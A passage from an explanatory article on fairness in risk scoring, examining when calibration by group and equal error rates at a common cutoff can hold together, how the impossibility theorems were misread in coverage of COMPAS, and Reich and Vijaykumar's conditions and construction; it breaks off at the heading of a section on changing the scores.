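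If the cutoff is raised to 0.9, the error rates no longer match. The true positive rates become 28.8% in L and 72% in H, and the false positive rates become 0.8% in L and 8% in H. The score is still calibrated, but positives are now two and a half times as likely to be flagged in H as in L. A decision-maker who considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad would use a cutoff of 0.5, which produces the same decisions. In this example, then, equalized odds fails for that decision-maker but holds for one who considers a missed positive 1.5 times as bad as a false positive.

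Averages can also hide differences, because a gap favoring one group at low cutoffs can cancel a gap favoring the other at high cutoffs. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, avoid this by averaging the absolute size of the gap. They prove that the result is never smaller than the difference in average scores. In the example, both measures are 0.252 for positives and 0.136 for negatives, because no cutoff gives L a higher rate than H.

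Making the error rates match at one cutoff does not make the overall imbalance go away. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show this with an equation for scores that are calibrated in the population as a whole. It sets a weighted sum of the balance gaps, plus a term for miscalibration between the groups, equal to the product of two numbers:

- the score's mean squared error, which is 0.118 in the example
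- the difference between a group's share of all positives and its share of all negatives, which for H is 71% − 38%, or 0.33

The product is 0.039. Since the score is calibrated by group, the miscalibration term is zero and the weighted balance gaps must add up to the whole product. Their sum is 0.071 × 0.252 + 0.154 × 0.136 = 0.039. The weights depend on how common each outcome is and how evenly the two groups are represented among people with that outcome.

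Any other score for the same people that is calibrated by group and has the same mean squared error would have the same weighted total. The balance gaps are averages over cutoffs, so removing the gap at 0.4 without changing the mean squared error makes the gap larger at other cutoffs.

### Petersen's smaller example

Eike Petersen gave a simpler example in the 2022 blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*. Two groups have 50 people each, with 40 positives in the first and 10 in the second. The decision flags every positive, plus 2 of the 10 negatives in the first group and 8 of the 40 in the second. Both groups therefore have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 20%.

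Petersen starts with these decisions and then finds scores to fit them. Everyone who is not flagged gets a score of 0, because none of them are positives. Every flagged person gets their own group's positive predictive value, which is 40/42 (about 0.95) in the first group and 10/18 (about 0.56) in the second. These scores are calibrated by group, and any common cutoff above 0 and up to 10/18 reproduces the original decisions. The scores cannot also be balanced. Positives average 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, and negatives average 0.19 and 0.11.

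This example is enough to prove that the two criteria are compatible, and it is easy to check by hand. However, a reader might be suspicious because the decision never misses a positive and because flagged people in different groups never have the same score, so calibration never has to hold at a score shared by flagged people in both groups. The example with four scores has neither feature. Its decision misses a fifth of the positives in each group, and all four scores occur in both groups.

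Reich and Vijaykumar use two scores per group, as Petersen does, in a general proof. They explain that they avoid the impossibility result by placing the constraints on "two separate algorithmic outputs rather than one", the score and the decision.

### Why an ordinary calibrated score rarely does this

The four-score example needs people to be distributed across the scores in an unusual way. The ratio of H members to L members is 0.30 at a score of 0.05, 12.5 at 0.3, 0.39 at 0.4 and 6.25 at 0.9. It rises, falls and rises again, whereas one might expect it to rise steadily with the score because H has the higher base rate.

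Camp (2025) proves in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* that if the ratio of H to L rises steadily with the score, error rates can't be equal at any common cutoff that leaves some people on each side. The theorem is for continuous scores, but the reason is easier to see with discrete ones. Calibration makes the share of positives at a given score the same in both groups, so the ratio of H to L at that score is the same among positives as among everyone. If that ratio rises with the score, the positives in H are concentrated at higher scores than the positives in L, and any such cutoff flags a larger share of H's positives than of L's. The same reasoning applies to negatives, so H has both the higher true positive rate and the higher false positive rate.

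Camp finds this pattern in the COMPAS data, where the ratio of Black to white defendants rises with the score. This rise explains the unequal error rates Chouldechova found across the range of cutoffs. Camp also cites evidence of rising ratios in data on loans, police searches and law school admissions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation with a similar result. The model's input is a signal that separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups. The score is the exact probability of a positive given the signal and the group's base rate, so it is calibrated by construction. Yet whenever both groups have the same cutoff, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

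Equal accuracy in this sense does not help, because the groups' error rates must match at the same cutoff. A ROC curve plots a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cutoff moves. Petersen and colleagues give an example of a calibrated score with identical ROC curves for two groups whose base rates are one third and two thirds. The score still violates separation, because the groups reach the same point on the curve at different cutoffs. In the four-score example, the ROC curves differ, but at a cutoff of 0.4 both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%.

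## How did the theorems come to be misread?

People usually summarize the two theorems by saying that calibration and equalized odds are incompatible unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Whether this is true depends on whether each condition applies to the score or to the decision. If both apply to the same output, the summary is roughly what the theorems prove. If calibration applies to the score and equalized odds to the decision, the four-score example is a counterexample. Many well-known versions of the summary are correct under the definitions given in their texts, some don't specify an output, and a few are wrong.

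### A headline and its article

In December 2016, Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson reported the new research to a general audience in ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*. They asked whether a formula could be "equally predictive for all races" without disparities in who suffers from its mistakes, given that Black people are rearrested more often than white people. They wrote that four groups of researchers had independently found that it could not.

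Parts of the article are accurate about the decision. Angwin and Larson explain that a formula with predictive parity leads to disparities in who is wrongly classified as high risk, which is close to Chouldechova's theorem. (They also write that the formula's design "guarantees" more such errors for Black defendants, which does not follow from predictive parity alone.)

Other parts of the article don't specify whether they refer to the scores or to decisions based on them. According to the article, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a risk score could be "equally predictive or equally wrong" for all races, but not both. The article defines neither phrase. A reader could easily take the first to mean calibration by group and the second to mean equal error rates at COMPAS's cutoff, and no theorem rules out that combination. The article also gives a "rate of accuracy for COMPAS scores" of about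 60% for both races. This appears to be the positive predictive value, which was 63% for Black and 59% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. If so, it describes the decision to flag everyone labeled medium or high, not the scores themselves.

Angwin and Larson also quote Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who had written in the Washington Post that it was "impossible for a risk score to satisfy both fairness criteria". Their argument was about two risk categories, "low" and "medium or high", and is correct for that case, but the sentence quoted alone seems to cover every kind of score. The fourth group was Hardt, Price and Srebro. It is odd to count them as having reached the same conclusion, because they had proposed equalized odds and constructed decisions that satisfy it.

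The article describes a partial way out. Chouldechova had changed how the COMPAS scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. From those numbers, it seems she raised the cutoff for Black defendants only. If so, every defendant kept the same score, and the scores were as close to sufficiency as before. The decision lost predictive parity, as her theorem requires. The change also required a separate cutoff for each race, and she told ProPublica that "you would have to treat people differently".

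Others repeated the headline without these details. Wisconsin's supreme court had recently upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, and in January 2017 the Wisconsin State Public Defender published *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017), which reused ProPublica's headline and presented the research as support for a racial bias challenge to the tool. The magazine Pacific Standard reprinted the article by Angwin and Larson as *Racial Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable*, dropping "researchers say". According to the line under that title, however, the disparity "can be addressed".

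### Three conditions called equalized odds

Academic authors usually define their terms, but their definitions differ. Pleiss and colleagues use "Equalized Odds" to mean balance, so they correctly restate Theorem 1.1 when they write that a classifier "cannot achieve both calibration and Equalized Odds" outside trivial cases. The theorem does not concern error rates at a particular cutoff.

Someone who read only the introduction to Pleiss and colleagues' paper would have little reason to suspect that the impossibility is about average scores. There, they credit Equalized Odds to Hardt and colleagues, describe it as a constraint on classification errors, and state that calibration rules it out in all but the most constrained cases. They extend the criterion to average scores only in their third section. They also report ProPublica's finding as one about averages, saying that Black defendants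 who did not reoffend had higher risk estimates on average than white defendants who did not. ProPublica mainly compared how many of these defendants had been flagged.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, distinguish three conditions that authors have called equalized odds and give each its own name:

| Their name | Condition | Four-score example | Possible for an imperfect score that is calibrated by group, if base rates differ? |
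|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Equalized Odds | Separation of the score | Fails | No |
| Equalized Odds | Balance | Fails | No |
| Threshold Equalized Odds | Equal error rates at one cutoff | Holds at 0.4 | Yes |

They prove that the strong condition implies the other two and that neither of those implies the other. An author who cites an impossibility result for "equalized odds" without defining the term could mean any of the three conditions, but the result holds for only two.

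Nielsen and Stewart drew these distinctions to correct a mistake unrelated to confusing scores with decisions. In a 2023 article, *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang had reported that Kleinberg and colleagues proved a conflict between sufficiency and separation of the score. Both conditions apply to the score, but the theorem is about calibration by group and balance. Beigang replaced calibration with a weaker condition, sufficiency, and balance with a stronger one, separation.

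Nielsen and Stewart add that sufficiency and separation can hold together in nontrivial cases. In their example, every positive in both groups has a score of 4/5 and every negative has a score of 3/4, while the groups' base rates are 2/3 and 1/2. Score and outcome determine each other in the same way in both groups, so both sufficiency and separation hold. This objection depends on what counts as trivial. Matsui Smola and Smola would call these scores perfect because they reveal every outcome, whereas Nielsen and Stewart reserve that word for scores that equal the outcome. Later in the same section, however, Nielsen and Stewart depart from their own usage and write that sufficiency is consistent with separation only in trivial scenarios, which their example contradicts.

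Elzayn and Goldin blur the same two conditions. They define balance as equal average scores across groups among people with the same outcome, but then explain perfect balance as the score being independent of group given the outcome, which is separation. This doesn't affect their accounting identity, because it uses only the averages.

The definition of "separation" varies too. *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, defines separation of a score at a single threshold and also calls it "equal odds". A reader who combined that definition with the textbook theorem that separation conflicts with sufficiency would wrongly conclude that a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates at a single threshold.

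The paper's measure of separation carries the opposite risk of making a large violation look small. It adds the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates before taking the absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate is about 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants and the false negative rate is about 20 points lower. Half the absolute value of the sum is less than one percentage point, so COMPAS nearly satisfies separation by this measure.

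### Calibration of a decision

Some authors use "calibration" for a condition on the decision. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) require that, among people who receive the same prediction, the share for whom it comes true be the same in every group. For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates. They define equalized odds for the same predictions and correctly call the two conditions "fundamentally incompatible". Readers go wrong only if they apply that phrase to calibrated probabilities.

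Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, uses the same definition but warns that it differs from the usual notion of a calibrated score and suggests that "predictive parity" may be a more appropriate name. He concludes that, degenerate cases aside, "no system can satisfy calibration and equalized odds at the same time". This is true under his definitions but misleading out of context, because a system can have more than one output. COMPAS, for example, produces a score from 1 to 10 and a label.

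The pattern continues in recent surveys. The background chapter of *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses one symbol for the "predicted score or label". Ferrara defines equalized odds and calibration (in the sense of sufficiency) for that symbol, and reports that no predictor can satisfy both when base rates differ, except in highly restrictive cases. This is correct for either a score or a label, as long as the symbol means the same thing in both conditions. But Ferrara describes equalized odds in practice as equal true and false positive rates, which suggests a label, while "calibration" will make most readers think of a score. A reader who applies equalized odds to the label and calibration to the score ends up with the false version of the result.

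*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is harder to classify. Its theorem is about a classifier with equal positive predictive values, which the book describes as the "calibration-type condition" that Northpointe invoked. The book then illustrates the theorem with the simulation of a calibrated score, in which the gap in error rates "does not close anywhere" as the threshold moves. Both statements are accurate, but the gap persists at every threshold because of how the simulated scores are distributed, not because of the theorem. A reader could reasonably conclude that calibration alone produces the gap, although the book does mention that using a different threshold for each group can equalize the error rates.

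### Where the claim is wrong

The clearest recent error is in Matsui Smola and Smola's introduction. They describe ProPublica's finding that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labeled "high risk" almost twice as often as white defendants, and Northpointe's reply that the score was calibrated. They then write that Kleinberg and colleagues showed "these two fairness criteria are incompatible". But the first criterion, as they describe it, concerns labels assigned at a cutoff, while the second concerns the score. Kleinberg and colleagues did not prove that those two criteria conflict.

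The formal part of the same paper is correct. It shows that calibration conflicts with separation, which requires equal error rates at every threshold. Matsui Smola and Smola also point out that, for a score with infinitely many possible values, equal error rates at finitely many thresholds do not establish separation. ProPublica's headline comparison used a single threshold. The mistake is therefore in how the introduction connects the theorem to COMPAS, and it does not affect the proofs.

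This confusion dates from when the theorems first appeared. The first version of Chouldechova's paper, which contained the mistaken step from the score to the decision, was already online when Angwin and Larson wrote their article. The corrected version came out in 2017, after the headline had begun to circulate.

### The published corrections

Reich and Vijaykumar circulated their correction in 2020 and published it in 2021. They explain that earlier authors had proved calibration and equal error rates incompatible when both apply to a risk score or both apply to a classifier. People "naturally" took this as evidence, they write, that the two are "incompatible altogether". They add that this reading led to speculation that COMPAS's calibration had made its unequal error rates inevitable. They cite Chouldechova for that speculation, though the citation fits the first version of her paper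 better than the second.

Their correction applies only to this pair of criteria. If the decision has equal error rates, its predictive values must still differ between groups, so a flag is more informative about members of one group than the other. They also acknowledge that equalizing error rates generally means changing the most accurate decisions, and that calibrating the score doesn't prevent the resulting loss of accuracy.

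Petersen and colleagues call it a "misconception" that calibration by group and equalized odds can hold together only in degenerate cases, and they attribute it to a misinterpretation of the original theorems. They explain in a footnote that people apply calibration to the risk scores and equalized odds to the yes-or-no predictions derived from them, although the theorem holds only if both apply to "the same entity". They don't name anyone who has made this mistake, so it is hard to tell from their account how common it is.

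Elzayn and Goldin also make their correction in a footnote. They say that Chouldechova's result focuses on binary classifiers and that Kleinberg and colleagues' result focuses on risk scores, and they place Reich and Vijaykumar "between these polar focuses". On their reading, the two criteria can be compatible because calibration applies when the model produces a score and equal error rates apply when someone acts on it.

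The short version is still in use despite these corrections. In their review of related work, Matsui Smola and Smola cite Kleinberg and colleagues, Chouldechova, and Pleiss and colleagues together as showing that "calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ". Those three papers apply the conditions to different outputs, and the review does not mention Reich and Vijaykumar.

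## Under what conditions can both hold?

Anyone free to design the score can satisfy both criteria at a common cutoff, provided the data predict the outcome well enough in both groups. How well they must predict it depends on the base rates and the cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar worked out the exact condition by finding which decisions have equal error rates across groups, which could come from a calibrated score, and when these sets overlap.

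### Decisions that a calibrated score can produce

Suppose a court has settled on a cutoff t and on whom to flag. By Proposition 3, some score that is calibrated by group produces exactly these decisions at t if and only if two conditions hold in each group:

- The positive predictive value is at least t.
- The false omission rate is below t.

The conditions are necessary because a calibrated score's positive predictive value is the average score of flagged people, who all have scores of t or more. Likewise, the false omission rate is the average score of unflagged people, who all have scores below t.

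The conditions are also sufficient. Give every flagged person the positive predictive value of their own group, and every unflagged person the false omission rate of their own group. In each group, the share of positives at each of these two scores then equals the score, so the score is calibrated. The cutoff lies between the two scores, so it reproduces the decisions. (If a group has no flagged people, the first condition drops out for that group. If it has no unflagged people, the second does.)

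In the four-score example, this two-valued score would be 0.5 or 0.06 for members of L and 0.8 or 0.2 for members of H. It leads to the same decisions as before at every common cutoff above 0.2 and up to 0.5. The original score did so only above 0.3 and up to 0.4. At a cutoff of 0.5, the two-valued score gives equal error rates instead of the very unequal ones the original score gave. However, it no longer separates people who originally scored 0.4 from people who scored 0.9.

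### Adding equal error rates

Write b_L and b_H for the two groups' base-rate odds, and c for the odds that correspond to the cutoff, t/(1 − t). By Bayes' rule, the odds of outcome 1 in group g are

- b_g · TPR/FPR among flagged people
- b_g · (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) among unflagged people.

Under equalized odds, each fraction is the same in both groups. The odds in H are therefore b_H/b_L times the odds in L, for both flagged and unflagged people. In the example, this factor is 4. Flagged people have odds of 1 in L and 4 in H, and unflagged people have odds of 1/16 in L and 1/4 in H.

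Two of the four conditions in Proposition 3 are now redundant. If flagged people in L are risky enough to be at or above the cutoff on average, flagged people in H certainly are. If unflagged people in H are safe enough to be below it on average, unflagged people in L are too. What remains is Theorem 4. A calibrated score can yield equalized odds at cutoff t exactly when some pair of error rates is attainable in both groups and satisfies

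- TPR/FPR ≥ c/b_L
- (1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR) > b_H/c.

At a cutoff of 0.4, c is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. In the example, TPR/FPR is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is more than 0.67/0.25 = 2.67. The ratio (1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR) is also 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is more than 1/0.67 = 1.5, so both inequalities hold.

### A test that leaves the cutoff open

Reich and Vijaykumar take the cutoff as given. If it is open, their two inequalities combine into one test. They don't state this corollary, but the derivation is short. The two inequalities together require

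b_H · (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) < c ≤ b_L · TPR/FPR.

Some cutoff satisfies this exactly when the left end is smaller than the right end. Rearranging, a common cutoff exists for a decision with equalized odds if and only if

[TPR/(1 − TPR)] / [FPR/(1 − FPR)] > b_H/b_L.

The left side is the decision's odds ratio, which medical researchers use to summarize how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones. The right side measures how far apart the base rates are. In the example, the odds ratio is (0.8/0.2)/(0.2/0.8) = 16 and the ratio of base-rate odds is 4, so the decision meets the condition.

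The test also shows how wide the range of usable cutoffs is. The highest usable cutoff odds are 16/4 = 4 times the lowest. The odds run from 0.25 to 1, which correspond to the cutoffs from 0.2 to 0.5 found above.

Suppose two groups have base rates of 20% and 50%, so their base-rate odds differ by a factor of 4. A decision that flags 60% of positives and 40% of negatives in both groups has an odds ratio of only 2.25, so no calibrated score could produce it at any common cutoff. If a decision is equally accurate for positives and negatives, it must be correct more than 67% of the time for a calibrated score to produce it at a common cutoff. In ProPublica's counts for COMPAS, the base-rate odds of Black and white defendants differ by a factor of only 1.63, so 56.1% accuracy would be enough.

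### Which error rates are attainable

Reich and Vijaykumar use a geometric picture from Hardt and colleagues to show which error rates the data allow. Each decision rule is plotted as one point per group, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Equalized odds means that both groups are at the same point.

A group's ROC curve starts at (0, 0), where a very high cutoff flags no one, and moves up and to the right as the cutoff falls, until everyone is flagged at (1, 1). A better score has a higher curve, and guessing produces the diagonal.

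Randomization makes the points below the curve achievable. A court that flips a coin to decide which of two cutoffs to use for each person reaches the midpoint between the two corresponding points. Flagging a random share of people gives a point on the diagonal. Reversing decisions gives points below the diagonal, which are worse than guessing.

The best score is the true probability of outcome 1 given the data. No decision based on the same data can be above its ROC curve, because the best policy is to flag everyone whose score exceeds some cutoff, whatever fixed weights someone puts on gaining true positives and avoiding false positives. Benger and Ligett prove a counterpart for predictive values. Among all ways to flag a given share of people, choosing those with the highest scores gives both the highest positive predictive value and the lowest false omission rate.

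Equalized odds requires a point that both groups can attain, so only points below both ROC curves are available. The upper edge of this region follows whichever curve is lower. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the group with the worst predictions limits the performance of any decision that satisfies equalized odds.

ProPublica's counts allow a rough check of whether COMPAS could have met both criteria. Neither paper includes this calculation. Flagging medium and high scores gives a false positive rate of 45% and a true positive rate of 72% for Black defendants, and 23% and 52% for white defendants. If the county had unflagged a random 15% of the flagged Black defendants and flagged a random 19% of the unflagged white defendants, both groups would have had a false positive rate of about 38% and a true positive rate of about 61%. The odds ratio between these two rates is about 2.6, well above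 1.63, so a calibrated score could have produced these decisions at any common cutoff from about 0.40 to 0.51.

Few people would want a court to flag defendants by lottery, and using all ten score levels would allow better error rates than using the labels alone. ProPublica's base rates are probably too high, and correcting them would move the range of cutoffs. Still, in these counts, a calibrated score led to equal error rates despite the difference in base rates.

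### The test at a given cutoff

On the same diagram, each inequality in Theorem 4 is a straight line. The first requires a point on or above the line that starts at (0, 0) and has slope c/b_L. The second requires a point above the line that ends at (1, 1) and has slope b_H's counterpart, c/b_H. The lines cross at

TPR = (b_H − c)/(b_H − b_L), FPR = (b_L/c) · TPR.

When the cutoff is between the two base rates, by Corollary 5, both criteria can hold if and only if the best score's ROC curve passes above this crossing point in both groups.

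One direction is immediate, because any point directly above the crossing point satisfies both inequalities. For the other direction, suppose one group's curve passes below the crossing point. The curve starts at (0, 0) and bends downward, so its ratio of true to false positive rates falls as it moves right, and it stays below the first line to the right of the crossing point. By the same reasoning from the curve's other end, it stays below the second line to the left of the crossing point. No attainable point then satisfies both inequalities.

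The population in the four-score example passes at every cutoff between its base rates:

| Cutoff | Crossing point: FPR | Crossing point: TPR | TPR on L's curve at that FPR | TPR on H's curve at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 88.9% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| 0.30 | 44.4% | 76.2% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| 0.40 | 16.7% | 44.4% | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| 0.45 | 7.4% | 24.2% | 46.4% | 66.7% |

All the crossing points in the table have an odds ratio of 4, which is the ratio of the two groups' base-rate odds. As the cutoff rises from the lower base rate to the higher one, the crossing point moves from (1, 1) to (0, 0) along the curve where the odds ratio is 4. This connects Corollary 5 to the odds-ratio test.

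### Cutoffs outside the range of the base rates

If the cutoff is at or below both base rates, Corollary 5 is always satisfied, but for an uninteresting reason. Everyone can have their group's base rate as a score, which flags everyone. If the cutoff is above both base rates, the same score flags no one. Error rates are equal in both cases, and the decision is useless. (The corollary as stated also covers a cutoff exactly equal to the higher base rate. That is a slip, because this score would then flag everyone in H and no one in L.)

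A further check, based on the factor b_H/b_L, shows whether a useful decision exists at such a cutoff. Suppose the base rates are 20% in L and 50% in H, and the cutoff is a risk of 60%, so c is 1.5. Flagged people in L must have odds of at least 1.5. Under equalized odds, flagged people in H then have odds four times as high, or at least 6, which is a risk of about 86%. So it must be possible to identify from the data some people in L with a risk of at least 60% and some in H with a risk of at least 86%. Otherwise, the only option is to flag no one.

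If the cutoff is below both base rates, the data must identify some people in H whose risk is below the cutoff, and some people in L whose odds are below a quarter of the cutoff odds. Reich and Vijaykumar note that when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, which pushes the cutoff toward 0 or 1, only the useless solutions remain.

### Better data

The two lines depend only on the base rates and the cutoff, so more informative features cannot move them. Such features can raise the ROC curves but never lower them, because a decision-maker can always ignore a feature. They therefore enlarge the set of solutions or leave it unchanged. Reich and Vijaykumar use this to argue against the common practice of deleting sensitive features for fairness, since deleting them can make the two criteria incompatible.

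It matters whose predictions improve, because more data about H will not help if L's curve is the one below the crossing point. Elzayn and Goldin cite empirical work from 2023 with a similar result for approximate fairness. It found that several criteria can often hold together if small violations are acceptable, and more often when the model performs better.

### Why an ordinary score rarely qualifies

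The tests above concern only whether a suitable score exists. A score trained only for accuracy will usually not be suitable, even if it is calibrated and the population passes every test. This follows from the slopes of the ROC curves.

*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) shows that the slope of the curve at a given score equals the odds of outcome 1 at that score divided by the base-rate odds. For a calibrated score, the odds at the cutoff are c. At a common cutoff, the slope is therefore c/b_L in L and c/b_H in H, so L's curve is steeper by a factor of b_H/b_L. In the four-score example, the segment for people who score 0.4 has a slope of 2.67 in L and 0.67 in H.

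In *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), the best cutoff is where the slope of the ROC curve equals the ratio of false-positive to false-negative costs, weighted by how common each outcome is. A decision-maker who applies the same costs to both groups will therefore choose points with different slopes whenever the base rates differ.

The slopes also explain why having the same ROC curve for both groups doesn't help. If the curve is smooth and strictly concave (bending downward everywhere), it has only one slope at each point. The groups' slopes differ at a common cutoff, so the groups must be at different points, with H always farther along the curve.

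Smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch, so they don't help either. The curves have to cross at the same cutoff, with L's curve steeper there by exactly the right factor, and ordinary training does nothing to bring this about.

Crossing ROC curves are not enough for both conditions to hold, because reaching the crossing point may require a different threshold for each group. In the four-score example, the curves cross a second time at a false positive rate of 34% and a true positive rate of 86%. To reach that point, a court would have to flag everyone in L who scores above 0.05 and some of those at 0.05, but in H only those above 0.3 and some of those at 0.3.

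### Separate cutoffs for each group

Equal error rates are much easier to achieve when each group can have its own cutoff. Hardt and colleagues call two ROC curves "matching" if they cover the same points, and "identical" if they also reach each point at the same cutoff. If the groups' curves match, one fixed cutoff per group is enough for equalized odds. If they don't, the best equal error rates may require randomizing between two cutoffs in at least one group. Everyone above both cutoffs is then flagged, no one below both is, and those in between are flagged at random.

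The simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is a mild case. Lowering the cutoff to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate brings its false positive rate to 26.9%, equal to the other group's, and its false negative rate to 26.6%.

Hardt and colleagues construct a more extreme population, in which the base rates are 12% for L and 88% for H and the groups have matching curves. Their formulas imply that cutoffs of 0.12 for L and 0.88 for H give both groups a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. These cutoffs flag a member of L with a risk of 15% but not a member of H with a risk of 85%. The odds ratio is 28, which is less than the ratio of the base-rate odds, about 55, so no calibrated score could lead to these decisions at a common cutoff.

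Calibration by group and equalized odds are always compatible if separate cutoffs for each group and randomization are acceptable. Separate cutoffs don't change the scores, so a calibrated score stays calibrated. The difficulty comes from requiring a common cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar require one because a decision-maker with calibrated scores and the same costs for everyone has no reason to use two. Their approach still uses group membership, but as an input to the score instead of the cutoff.

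### Must the ROC curves intersect?

According to *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, both criteria can hold only if the two groups' ROC curves intersect at the shared error rates, which Petersen considers highly unlikely in practice. Reich and Vijaykumar require only that both curves pass above a certain point. These claims are compatible because they concern different scores.

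Petersen's remark is about a fixed score with a fixed cutoff, for which equalized odds does require the two groups' ROC curves to intersect at that cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar's condition is about the best score that the data allow, which a designer can use to build a new score whose curves intersect. In the example with a cutoff of 0.5, the original score puts L at (0.8%, 28.8%) and H at (8%, 72%), where each pair gives the false positive rate and then the true positive rate. The two-valued score puts both groups at (20%, 80%) by merging people at 0.4 with people at 0.9, and people at 0.05 with people at 0.3.

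Petersen also mentions a weaker requirement, that the areas under the two ROC curves be equal. Each area is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting half. The curves can't be identical unless these areas are equal, but error rates can be equal at a single cutoff even if the areas differ. In the four-score example, the areas are 0.84 in L and 0.87 in H.

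### Several cutoffs

Many tools sort people into more than two categories. COMPAS, for example, has three labels and therefore two cutoffs. The argument behind Theorem 4 extends to such tools, although the following derivation is not in Reich and Vijaykumar's paper.

If equalized odds holds at two neighboring cutoffs with some people scored between them, both groups have the same share of their positives between the cutoffs, because that share is the true positive rate at the lower cutoff minus the true positive rate at the upper one. The same reasoning applies to negatives, using false positive rates. By Bayes' rule, the odds of outcome 1 among people between the cutoffs are therefore higher in H than in L by a factor of b_H/b_L. Since the score is calibrated, both groups' odds must also lie between the values of t/(1 − t) at the two cutoffs. So t/(1 − t) must grow by more than a factor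 of b_H/b_L from the lower cutoff to the upper one.

With base rates of 20% and 50%, the factor is 4. If the lowest cutoff is 0.2, the next must be above 0.5 and the one after that above 0.8. With the COMPAS factor of 1.63, the cutoffs can be closer together. A cutoff of 0.40 between "low" and "medium" would require one above 0.52 between "medium" and "high", which is easy to meet.

For error rates to be equal at all nine cutoffs between the ten COMPAS scores, the cutoff odds would have to grow by a factor of more than 1.63 from each cutoff to the next. Over the eight steps, that is a factor of about 50, for instance from a cutoff of 0.12 to one of 0.88. The scores probably don't spread people out that far, since Flores and colleagues found rearrest rates of around 30% in the low category and 75% in the high category.

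As the number of cutoffs grows, neighboring ones eventually get too close together for the groups' odds between them to differ by a factor of b_H/b_L, as equalized odds requires. In the limit, equalized odds has to hold at every cutoff, a condition called separation. Two cutoffs can then enclose a single score, where calibration makes the groups' odds equal, so both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect. The impossibility theorem for scores is the limiting case of a constraint that is weak for one or two cutoffs.

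Matsui Smola and Smola describe a similar approach to the limit with a different set of criteria. Each criterion is a weighted average of the gap in error rates over all cutoffs, and the criteria are chosen to be as informative as possible about the score in question. If a calibrated score satisfies the best m of them, the average distance between score and outcome in each group is at most 1/√(m + 1) divided by the difference in base rates. This bound goes to zero slowly as m grows. With base rates of 20% and 50%, more than a hundred criteria are needed to rule out giving everyone in L a score of 0.2.

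### An uncertain cutoff

A developer may know only roughly which cutoff a bank or court will use. If the cutoff could be anywhere within ε of t, Reich and Vijaykumar require that nobody have a score in that interval, so every cutoff in it leads to the same decisions. The first inequality in Theorem 4 must then hold with t + ε in place of t, and the second with t − ε. This leaves fewer solutions and makes the score less accurate.

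Petersen and colleagues mention a proposal to require equal error rates at every threshold in a given range. The result on several cutoffs implies that, if the base rates differ, a calibrated score with values strictly between 0 and 1 can meet this requirement only if nobody's score falls inside the range. In the four-score population, the two-valued score has a gap from 0.2 to 0.5, which is wide enough for a court that weighs a missed positive anywhere from one to almost four times as heavily as a false positive.

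### More than two groups

Reich and Vijaykumar's conditions extend to any number of groups. The error rates must be attainable in every group. b_L becomes the lowest base-rate odds among the groups, and b_H becomes the highest. Groups in between satisfy the inequalities automatically. A developer can cover several attributes at once, such as race and sex, by treating each combination as its own group. If both criteria hold for every combination, they also hold for men and women overall and for each race overall.

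Each added group can make the test harder to pass, either because its predictions are worse or because its base rate is more extreme. Adding a group with a base rate of 10% to the four-score example would raise the ratio of the highest to the lowest base-rate odds from 4 to 9. The decision's odds ratio of 16 would still be large enough, if its error rates were attainable in the new group. If the new group's base rate were 5%, the ratio would be 19, which exceeds 16, so no common cutoff would work for those error rates.

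## How is such a score built, and what does it cost?

Reich and Vijaykumar start from the most accurate score the data allow and find the equal error rates that are best for the decision-maker. They then change people's scores as little as possible until using the same cutoff for every group produces those rates. The new score is calibrated by group, but it is less informative than the original and usually leads to more mistakes.

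### Stage 1: choosing the error rates

The decision-maker first specifies k, which is how bad a false positive is relative to a missed positive. This fixes the cutoff at k/(k + 1). If p is the base rate of the whole population, a decision with equalized odds has an average cost per person of

k · (1 − p) · FPR + p · (1 − TPR).

Among the pairs of error rates that both groups can attain and that meet the two inequalities from the previous section, the designer chooses the one that minimizes this cost. This is computationally easy because the cost is linear in the two rates and the allowed pairs form a convex region.

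We can return to the four-score population and assume that its scores are the best available. At a cutoff of 0.4, the error rates are already equal, so nothing needs to change. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, however, k is 1 and the cutoff is 0.5. The original score then flags only people at 0.9, with true positive rates of 28.8% in L and 72% in H. Stage 1 selects a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80% for both groups, which raises the total number of mistakes among the 20,000 people from 3,288 to 4,000.

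### Stage 2: changing the scores

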